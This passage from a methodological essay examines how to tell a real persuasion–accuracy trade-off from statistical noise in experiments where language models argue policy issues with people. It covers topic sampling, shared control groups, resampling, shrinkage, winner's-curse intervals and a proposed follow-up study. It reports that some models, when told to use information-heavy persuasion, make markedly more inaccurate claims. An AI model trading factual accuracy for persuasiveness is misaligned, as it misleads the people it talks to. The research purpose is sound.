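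Tal Yarkoni broadened the argument in *The Generalizability Crisis* (2020), writing that psychologists often draw conclusions about whole classes of situations from statistical models that cover only the particular materials they used. Hackenburg and colleagues cite Yarkoni when they describe their 707 issues and 19 models as an unusually large and diverse sample. That defence is strong for the issues but weaker for the prompts, because each of the eight strategies had only one wording. The information prompt asks for specific studies and little-known facts, and another prompt built around evidence might leave out that request and reduce accuracy less.

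One reply is that researchers may care only about the topics they tested. A regulator studying how chatbots argue about immigration, for example, doesn't need a standard error that allows for how they argue about transport. If the population of interest has N topics and the study draws T of them at random, the topic part of the variance is roughly (τ²/T)(1 − T/N), which is zero when the study includes all N. On this view, the British standard errors are correct for the British list of topics.

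Nobody drew the topics on the British list at random, so a formula for random samples doesn't apply to them. But this makes the conclusions less certain, since a hand-picked list can be biased as well as small. Researchers can instead sample topics at random. For the party-cue experiment that Clifford and Rainey used, researchers drew 48 policies at random from a database of American poll questions, so the results apply to a defined population.

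Clifford and Rainey defend single-topic experiments for some purposes. If an effect usually has the same direction everywhere, one well-chosen topic can be enough to show that it exists. This works for testing whether chatbots can persuade at all, but less well for a front, where the leading conditions are often within 1 or 2 pp of each other and a modest change in one difference can decide which condition dominates. Anyone who uses a front to choose a model for general use should therefore include the topic term, though it can be left out of results reported only for a fixed list of topics.

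### From policy issues to health, products and science

The British list includes health policy, such as waiting times and the funding of social care, but not medical questions, such as whether a vaccine is safe. Adding more policy issues would make the front more precise for policy but no more informative about medicine. If the difference between two conditions varies between domains with a standard deviation of ω, then a claim about domains in general that is based on a study of one domain has an error of ω, whether the study uses 10 topics or 697.

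How much persuasiveness a model loses by staying truthful probably varies by domain. Many medical and scientific questions have a well-supported answer, so the loss probably depends on which side the model argues for, as it did with conspiracy theories. Most policy questions have some good evidence on both sides, so the loss there is probably between the losses from arguing for a right answer and for a wrong one.

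There may be only a dozen facts worth knowing about a particular product, such as a kettle, so a model that has to make 25 claims about it would run out of facts much sooner than one arguing about carbon emissions. The information prompt could therefore reduce accuracy more for products, though a checker with the manufacturer's specifications could catch the errors more easily.

Researchers could find out how the choice of topics moves the points by randomly assigning the same models and prompts to topics from several domains in one study. Drawing a separate front for each domain would show whether the same conditions are on all of them. This would be more useful than averaging the domains into a single front, which would still have an error of 1.5 pp with four domains and ω = 3.

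## Telling a real frontier from noise

Even with well-chosen topics, a study can find a frontier among conditions that don't differ. Suppose 20 conditions all have a true persuasion effect of 10 pp and a true accuracy of 80%, and the measurement errors on the two axes are independent. An average of about 3.6 conditions will lie on the measured frontier. The frontier is a single point only if the same condition scores highest on both axes, which happens in 5% of such studies. The other 95% would show a downward-sloping frontier.

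### What a chance front looks like

In the third British experiment, about 330 people were in each condition, which combined one prompt with one OpenAI model, either with or without reward-model selection. At that size, a condition's own standard error is about 0.85 pp for persuasion and 1 point for accuracy. If 20 such conditions all had a true effect of 10 pp and a true accuracy of 80%, some would still look better than others by chance. The highest of 20 random draws is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the most persuasive condition would seem to have an effect of 11.6 pp (10 + 1.87 × 0.85) and an accuracy of about 80%. The most accurate would seem to have an accuracy of 81.9% and an effect of about 10 pp.

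A reader of this plot would conclude that gaining 1.6 pp of persuasion means losing 1.9 points of accuracy, or 1.2 points per pp. That is not far below the 2 points per pp that GPT-4.5 lost with the information prompt, so we can't use the slope to tell a real frontier from one produced by chance. We can use the distances, because the information prompt moved GPT-4.5 by 5 pp in persuasion and 10 points in accuracy, several times further than these errors would.

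The points at the ends of a front are usually overestimates, and the size of the error depends on how close the competitors are. Suppose two conditions have a true gap of g, and the standard error of the difference between them is θ. The higher score then overstates the condition it belongs to by

θ · φ(g/θ)

on average, where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. With θ = 0.9 pp, the overstatement is 0.36 pp if the conditions are equally good and 0.03 pp if they differ by 2 pp. It grows with the number of close competitors, reaching 1.6 pp among the 20 equal conditions.

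A condition can also appear in the middle of a front by chance. If another condition is actually slightly better on both axes, a small error in measuring either one is enough to hide this.

### Conditions that share a control group

To tell which British conditions are really on the frontier, we need the errors of the differences between them. The published errors are mostly for differences from the control group, and combining these in the usual way makes the comparisons too cautious.

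In the third experiment, without reward-model selection, the March 2025 GPT-4o had an effect of 11.76 pp and GPT-4.5 an effect of 10.51 pp, each with a standard error of 0.43. Treating the two errors as independent gives √(0.43² + 0.43²) = 0.61 for the difference of 1.25 pp, which is barely two standard errors. But the control group's error is common to both effects and cancels in the difference, so the correct formula is

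error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2·SE_control²).

The direct comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues has a standard error of 0.44 pp, so the gap is nearly three standard errors. These figures imply that the control group's standard error was about 0.30 pp. Checking whether the two confidence intervals overlap would be even more cautious. They overlap from 10.9 to 11.4 pp, although the p-value for the difference is 0.004.

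Accuracy has no control group, so the ordinary formula works there.

### A front from the third experiment

The table gives the four models' results with the information prompt and with the other seven prompts combined, sorted by persuasion. Standard errors are in brackets. Each row includes conversations with and without reward-model selection and personalization.

| Model and prompt | Persuasion effect (pp) | Claim accuracy (share of claims, %) | On the observed front? |
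|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, information | 15.51 (0.71) | 72.2 (0.65) | yes |
| GPT-4o (March 2025), information | 15.37 (0.70) | 62.1 (0.73) | no |
| GPT-4o (March 2025), other | 11.84 (0.31) | 78.3 (0.38) | yes |
| Grok-3, information | 11.81 (1.01) | 44.9 (1.24) | no |
| GPT-4.5, other | 10.49 (0.32) | 82.0 (0.36) | yes |
| GPT-4o (August 2024), information | 10.37 (0.63) | 84.4 (0.68) | yes |
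| Grok-3, other | 9.00 (0.44) | 73.2 (0.65) | no |
| GPT-4o (August 2024), other | 8.52 (0.30) | 89.5 (0.41) | yes |

In a table sorted this way, a condition is on the front if its accuracy is higher than that of every row above it. Five of the eight qualify. If the two scores were unrelated, the front would contain an average of 2.7 of the eight conditions, and it would contain five or more about 6% of the time.

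The persuasion errors in the "other" rows are slightly too small. The published degrees of freedom imply that the analysis counted every control participant twice in those rows. Correcting this would raise the newer GPT-4o's error from 0.31 to about 0.37. Comparisons between conditions don't depend on the control group, so the double counting doesn't affect them once we remove the right amount of control-group error. Errors calculated this way match those of the direct comparisons that Hackenburg and colleagues published to within about 0.01 pp.

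Going by the estimates alone, one condition dominates the other in seven pairs. Dominance requires an advantage in both accuracy and persuasion, so the evidence for it is only as strong as the evidence on the weaker of the two. With the information prompt, for instance, GPT-4.5 is 10.0 points more accurate than the newer GPT-4o, a gap of about ten standard errors. But its estimated lead in persuasion is only 0.14 pp, with a standard error of 0.90. GPT-4.5 could be as much as 1.6 pp less persuasive, so we can't say that it dominates.

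In five of the seven pairs, the leading condition is ahead by at least two standard errors on both axes, and Grok-3 is the weaker model in all five. Even after a strict correction for testing all 28 possible pairs, at least one other condition dominates each of Grok-3's two conditions. The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that Grok-3 was off the frontier, but it doesn't establish that any OpenAI condition dominates another.

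We can test how secure each place on the front is by repeatedly redrawing every score from a normal distribution centred on its estimate. Four of the five conditions on the front stay there in at least 99% of draws. GPT-4.5 with the other prompts stays in only 58%, because the older GPT-4o with the information prompt is more accurate and only 0.12 pp less persuasive. The newer GPT-4o with the information prompt is off the front based on the estimates alone, but is on it in 44% of draws.

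Reasonable changes to the analysis affect the same uncertain places:

- If people who dropped out had kept their initial attitudes, the older GPT-4o with the information prompt would score 10.18 pp and GPT-4.5 with the other prompts 10.05 pp. The older GPT-4o would then dominate GPT-4.5, leaving four conditions on the front.
- Using the mean accuracy rating instead of the share of accurate claims leaves the same five conditions on the front.
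- Using the approximate number of false claims per conversation removes the older GPT-4o with the information prompt and keeps GPT-4.5 with the other prompts.

Sampling error therefore makes some places on this front uncertain, but it doesn't explain the front as a whole. The eight persuasion scores have a standard deviation of 2.6 pp, while their typical error is about 0.5 pp once the control group's share of that error is removed. The accuracy scores vary even more relative to their errors.

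### The same models, tested again

Standard errors estimate how much a result would change with new participants if everything else stayed the same. The British researchers used some models in more than one experiment, so we can see how much the results changed in practice.

Measured persuasion was stable across the three experiments. The August 2024 GPT-4o scored 8.43, 8.45 and 8.62 pp, although the first experiment used ten issues and the others used 697. (The 8.8 pp given earlier for the ten issues covers only people who also answered a month later.) GPT-4.5 scored 11.4 pp in the second experiment and 10.5 in the third, a difference of about one standard error. The 405-billion-parameter Llama model changed most, falling from 8.7 pp on the ten issues to 7.6 on the longer list, a difference of 2.2 standard errors.

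Accuracy was much less stable. The next table compares the second and third experiments, which used the same issues and the same eight prompts.

| Model and prompt | Persuasion effect (pp) | Share of accurate claims (%) | Mean rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, information | 14.7 → 15.5 | 56 → 72 | 59 → 67 |
| GPT-4.5, other | 11.0 → 10.5 | 70 → 82 | 70 → 75 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024), information | 9.9 → 10.4 | 73 → 84 | 72 → 78 |
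| GPT-4o (August 2024), other | 8.2 → 8.5 | 82 → 90 | 80 → 83 |

GPT-4.5's accuracy with the information prompt rose by 16 points, about nine standard errors. Hackenburg and colleagues don't appear to explain the change. Excluding conversations without claims probably didn't cause it, because in the second experiment every conversation that used this prompt with either of these two models contained at least one claim. GPT-4.5 also made a similar number of claims per conversation with this prompt in both experiments (21 and 22).

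The two accuracy measures were related differently within experiments than between them. When two conditions in the same experiment differed by 10 points in their share of accurate claims, their mean ratings typically differed by 8 to 10 points, as we would expect if one condition had more claims rated near 0 and fewer rated near 100. Between experiments, a 10-point rise in the share went with a rise of only 4 to 5 points in the mean rating. We would expect this smaller rise if claims moved to 90 or 95 from 50, the rating the checker may give to claims it can't classify as accurate or inaccurate.

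This suggests the fact-checker found support for more of the doubtful claims in the third experiment. The checking ran from 1 April to 18 May 2025. The second experiment ended on 10 April and the third began on 17 April, so the search model or the available web pages could have changed between the two rounds of checking. But the researchers haven't published the order in which they checked the claims, and the persuading models may have changed too.

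A general change in the checker's strictness can't explain all the differences between the three experiments. From the first to the second, the older GPT-4o's share of accurate claims fell by 5.6 points while the larger Llama model's rose by 3.4. The issues also changed between those experiments, and the new issues may have suited one model better than the other.

These shifts of 7 to 16 points in the same condition's accuracy between experiments are larger than the 2 to 6 points that separate neighbouring conditions on the front. Combining the experiments in one plot could therefore reverse a result. GPT-4.5 had an effect of 11.0 pp and an accuracy of 70% with the other prompts in the second experiment. With the information prompt in the third, it had an effect of 15.5 pp and an accuracy of 72%. Comparing those two points would suggest that the information prompt improves both persuasion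 and accuracy, but within each experiment accuracy was much lower with that prompt.

The four conditions in the table ranked in the same order on each axis in both experiments, and no condition dominated another in either. The size of the trade-off is less certain. Using the information prompt with GPT-4.5 lowered accuracy by about 4 points for each percentage point of persuasion gained in the second experiment and by about 2 in the third, though the estimate of the persuasion gain in the second was imprecise (3.7 pp, with a standard error of about 1.3).

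Persuasion scores may also be stable only within a single task. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published automated tests of persuasiveness on the same 15 models. In one test the model tries to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat, and in another it plays a con artist seeking a donation. Seven models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

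To check whether noise explained the disagreement, Dementaviciute and colleagues split each test's items in half and measured how well the two halves agreed. They then used these reliabilities, r_a and r_b, to estimate how strongly two tests would correlate without noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(r_a · r_b)

Among the eight tests with a reliability of at least 0.80, the model rankings had an average correlation of 0.25. Correcting for unreliability, with both reliabilities at 0.80, raises this only to 0.31, so the tests disagreed mostly for other reasons. Refusals were one of them, and lowered agreement by about a quarter. The tests used simulated listeners or automatic scoring, so rankings based on human attitudes might be more consistent. But a frontier based on attitudes to British policy needn't contain the same models as one based on donations.

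### Resampling the front

A bootstrap measures the uncertainty of a whole front. Researchers resample the original participants with replacement, recompute the front, and repeat this thousands of times. They should keep each person's attitude change and conversation together, because errors on the two axes may be related. They should also use the same resampled control group for every condition. The share of repetitions in which a condition is on the front indicates how secure its place is. The 58% and 44% above come from a simpler version that uses only the published estimates and errors.

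Resampling treats the observed differences as if they were the true differences. If two conditions are equally good, the one that scored higher in the original sample will win 75% of the resamples on average, when the right figure is 50%. Resampling also can't reveal a problem that affects the whole sample, such as a change in the fact-checker.

Dementaviciute and colleagues bootstrapped over test items to put intervals on the agreement between their rankings. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't publish a bootstrapped front, but researchers with the participant-level scores could produce one without collecting new data.

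### Shrinking the estimates

Another remedy is to pull each score towards the average, and to pull noisy scores further:

corrected score = m + v/(v + σ²) · (measured score − m)

Here m is the average score, v is the variance of the true effects and σ is the standard error of this condition's score. For persuasion, v is about 6.6 across the eight British points. GPT-4.5's effect with the information prompt would shrink only from 15.5 to 15.3 pp, because its standard error is small compared with the differences between the true effects.

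Shrinkage matters more for that experiment's 128 combinations of model, selection, prompt and personalization, whose standard errors are about 1.3 pp. If their true effects vary by the same amount, an estimate of 17 pp would shrink to 15.8 pp when the average is 11 pp.

The formula works best if the true effects follow a bell curve around m. If one condition really is exceptional, the formula pulls it back too far. Bradley Efron's *Tweedie's formula and selection bias* (2011), which *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (2025) cites, describes a more flexible correction:

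corrected score = x + σ² · (slope of log f at x)

where x is the measured score and f is the density of all the measured scores. Above the peak of f the slope is negative, so high scores come down. This doesn't require a bell curve for the true effects, but it takes many conditions to estimate f well, and eight are far too few.

Shrinking the persuasion and accuracy estimates separately ignores any relationship between them. A joint model can use that relationship, but if accuracy generally falls as persuasion rises, it will pull uncertain estimates towards a downward-sloping line. A new condition that was both persuasive and accurate would then look more ordinary than it is, at least until many people had tested it.

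Hackenburg and colleagues used related Bayesian models to estimate how persuasion varies with model size and information density, but not to correct each condition's position on the frontier.

### Choosing on one half and scoring on the other

Researchers can avoid overstating the winners' scores by using half the participants to decide which conditions are on the frontier and the other half to estimate those conditions' scores. A lucky error in the first half doesn't carry over to the second. If some of the chosen conditions dominate others in the second half, the frontier was partly luck.

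Splitting the data in half makes errors about 1.4 times as large. With 128 combinations, each half would have only about 70 people per combination, so a study should use this method with a few large groups. Cross-fitting reduces the loss of precision by using each part of the data in turn for scoring.

Hackenburg and colleagues used cross-fitting to estimate the most persuasive combination. It would also work for a frontier if they chose the most persuasive condition above each of several minimum levels of accuracy. But splitting a single study can't correct for its choice of topics or fact-checker, since both halves share them.

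### Intervals for a selected winner

Statisticians have also developed intervals that use all the data and correct for the selection. The best known come from *Inference on winners* (2024), by the economists Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey. One approach builds the interval from the true values that are plausible given both the winner's score and the fact that it won.

*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) gives a simple test of this kind. Suppose we want to know whether the winner's true effect is above some value c. We calculate a p-value for each condition against c and compare the smallest, p₁, with the second smallest, p₂. At the 10% level, we conclude that the winner's effect exceeds c only if

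p₁ ≤ 0.1 · p₂.

A close runner-up makes this very hard to satisfy. In the British table, GPT-4.5 with the information prompt beat the newer GPT-4o by 0.14 pp, and each has a standard error of about 0.64 pp, excluding the control group's sampling error. If we ignored the selection, we could be 90% confident that GPT-4.5's effect is above 14.7 pp. The test above lowers that limit to 8.8 pp, because GPT-4.5 had to score above 15.37 to win, and its score of 15.51 adds almost no information about its true effect beyond that.

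A lower limit of 8.8 pp is needlessly pessimistic. A simultaneous interval, designed to hold for all eight conditions at once, would put the limit at 14.1 pp and be valid whichever condition won. The hybrid method of Andrews and colleagues uses a very wide simultaneous interval to rule out extreme values and the conditional method for the rest. With a 99% simultaneous interval, the hybrid lower limit for GPT-4.5 couldn't fall below about 13.6 pp. When the winner is far ahead, the hybrid limit is close to the ordinary one.

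These calculations leave out the control group's error and treat the scores as otherwise independent. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) offers an alternative, the zoom correction, which also works when scores are correlated and adapts to how severe the selection bias is.

Researchers could apply such methods to a front by setting a minimum accuracy and treating the most persuasive condition that meets it as the winner. At a minimum of 80%, the British winner is GPT-4.5 with the other prompts. If a condition's accuracy is close to the minimum, the interval should also account for uncertainty about whether the condition qualifies. No published persuasion study appears to have used these intervals.

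### Spending participants on doubtful points

A study that gives every condition the same number of participants uses many of them on questions it could answer with fewer. Grok-3's accuracy with the information prompt, for example, was so low that a small pilot would have revealed it. Budszuhn and colleagues developed a sampling method for noisy optimization problems that uses a bootstrap to estimate how likely one option is to dominate another, then uses that probability to determine where further measurements are worthwhile.

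For persuasion, such a plan needs a tolerance, a gap below which it treats two conditions as tied. Without one, it would use nearly all its participants to compare conditions that barely differ. If the true gap between GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o with the information prompt is 0.14 pp, a study would need about 190,000 people per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Few users of the plot would care about a difference that small. Showing that two equally persuasive conditions are within 1 pp of each other would take about 4,100 people per condition.

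Adaptive sampling introduces its own bias. A condition that scores low by chance in the first round may get no more participants, which leaves its score too low. Researchers should therefore compare the final conditions using only data from a new round, with everyone assigned at random in the same period. No published persuasion experiment appears to have used adaptive sampling to estimate a frontier.

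### A study that could settle more of the question

None of these remedies could show whether a different fact-checker, set of topics or truth instruction would change the front, but a new study could vary all three. It would be built around the four truth prompts described earlier, which range from permitting invented claims to requiring a source for every claim. Testing each prompt on two models from different companies would give eight conditions.

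The four prompts should ask for the same number of claims, perhaps 15 per conversation. Otherwise, the strictest prompt might reduce persuasion just by making the model say less. Researchers would also need to report how many claims the model made under each prompt, since it may be unable to find 15 under a strict one.

| Conditions | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Two models, each with four truth prompts | 8 | Measure how persuasion changes as the demand for truth rises |
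| Exact copies of two of those conditions | 2 | Show how much scores vary when nothing differs |
| Systems built to be both persuasive and accurate | 2 | Try to dominate the other conditions |
| Control group | 1 | Measure the persuasion effects |

Unlike the systems in the British experiments, the two specially built ones would be designed to be both persuasive and accurate. One of them could combine reward-model selection with a filter for inaccurate replies, as long as the filter isn't the study's own fact-checker.

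With 1,500 people in each group, the study would have 19,500 participants, about as many as the third British experiment. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a 2 pp difference between neighbouring truth prompts, after correcting for six comparisons. Measured persuasion should differ by less than about 1.1 pp between each exact copy and its original 95% of the time. A much larger difference would mean that the usual standard errors leave out a source of variation.

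Researchers would run every condition in two rounds a few months apart, with the same model versions and 750 people per group in each round. They would use the first round to choose the frontier and the second to score it, which protects the scores from selection bias. Running two rounds also repeats the comparison that revealed the change in accuracy between the British experiments.

The 300 topics would be drawn at random from a published list. Half would be well documented and half poorly documented, with the sides of the argument balanced. Five people in each group would discuss each topic, so every group would have exactly the same mix.

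To measure accuracy, two machine fact-checkers from different companies would rate all the claims after the second round, in one batch and in random order. They would have an "insufficient evidence" option. Any change in the checkers while they rate the batch would then affect all conditions and both rounds alike. To detect such a change, the checkers would also rate a fixed set of several hundred claims at the beginning and end of the batch.

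People would check at least 1,200 claims from each of the 12 persuasive conditions, without knowing the model, prompt or round. The study would use their ratings to correct the machine's scores, and could then detect differences as small as about 4 points, though this threshold would be somewhat higher if errors within a conversation are related. At ten minutes each, checking 14,400 claims would take 2,400 hours, and having two people rate every claim would double that. This is expensive but would provide human evidence on accuracy for every point on the plot.

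If persuasion fell as the prompts demanded more truthfulness, in both rounds and with accuracy scores corrected by people, these models would have a real trade-off under these prompts. If it fell only on poorly documented topics, that would support AISI's suggestion that models run out of reliable facts. If accuracy rose while persuasion stayed within 1 pp, the looser prompts would have reduced accuracy with little or no gain in persuasion. If the automated ratings showed a loss of accuracy that the human ratings didn't, the apparent trade-off would have come from errors by the automated fact-checker.

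The two specially built systems would test the limit claim. If either dominated the most persuasive ordinary condition in the second round, that condition was never on the attainable frontier. If neither did, the claim would have survived two serious attempts to refute it. There is no comparable evidence for the British front.
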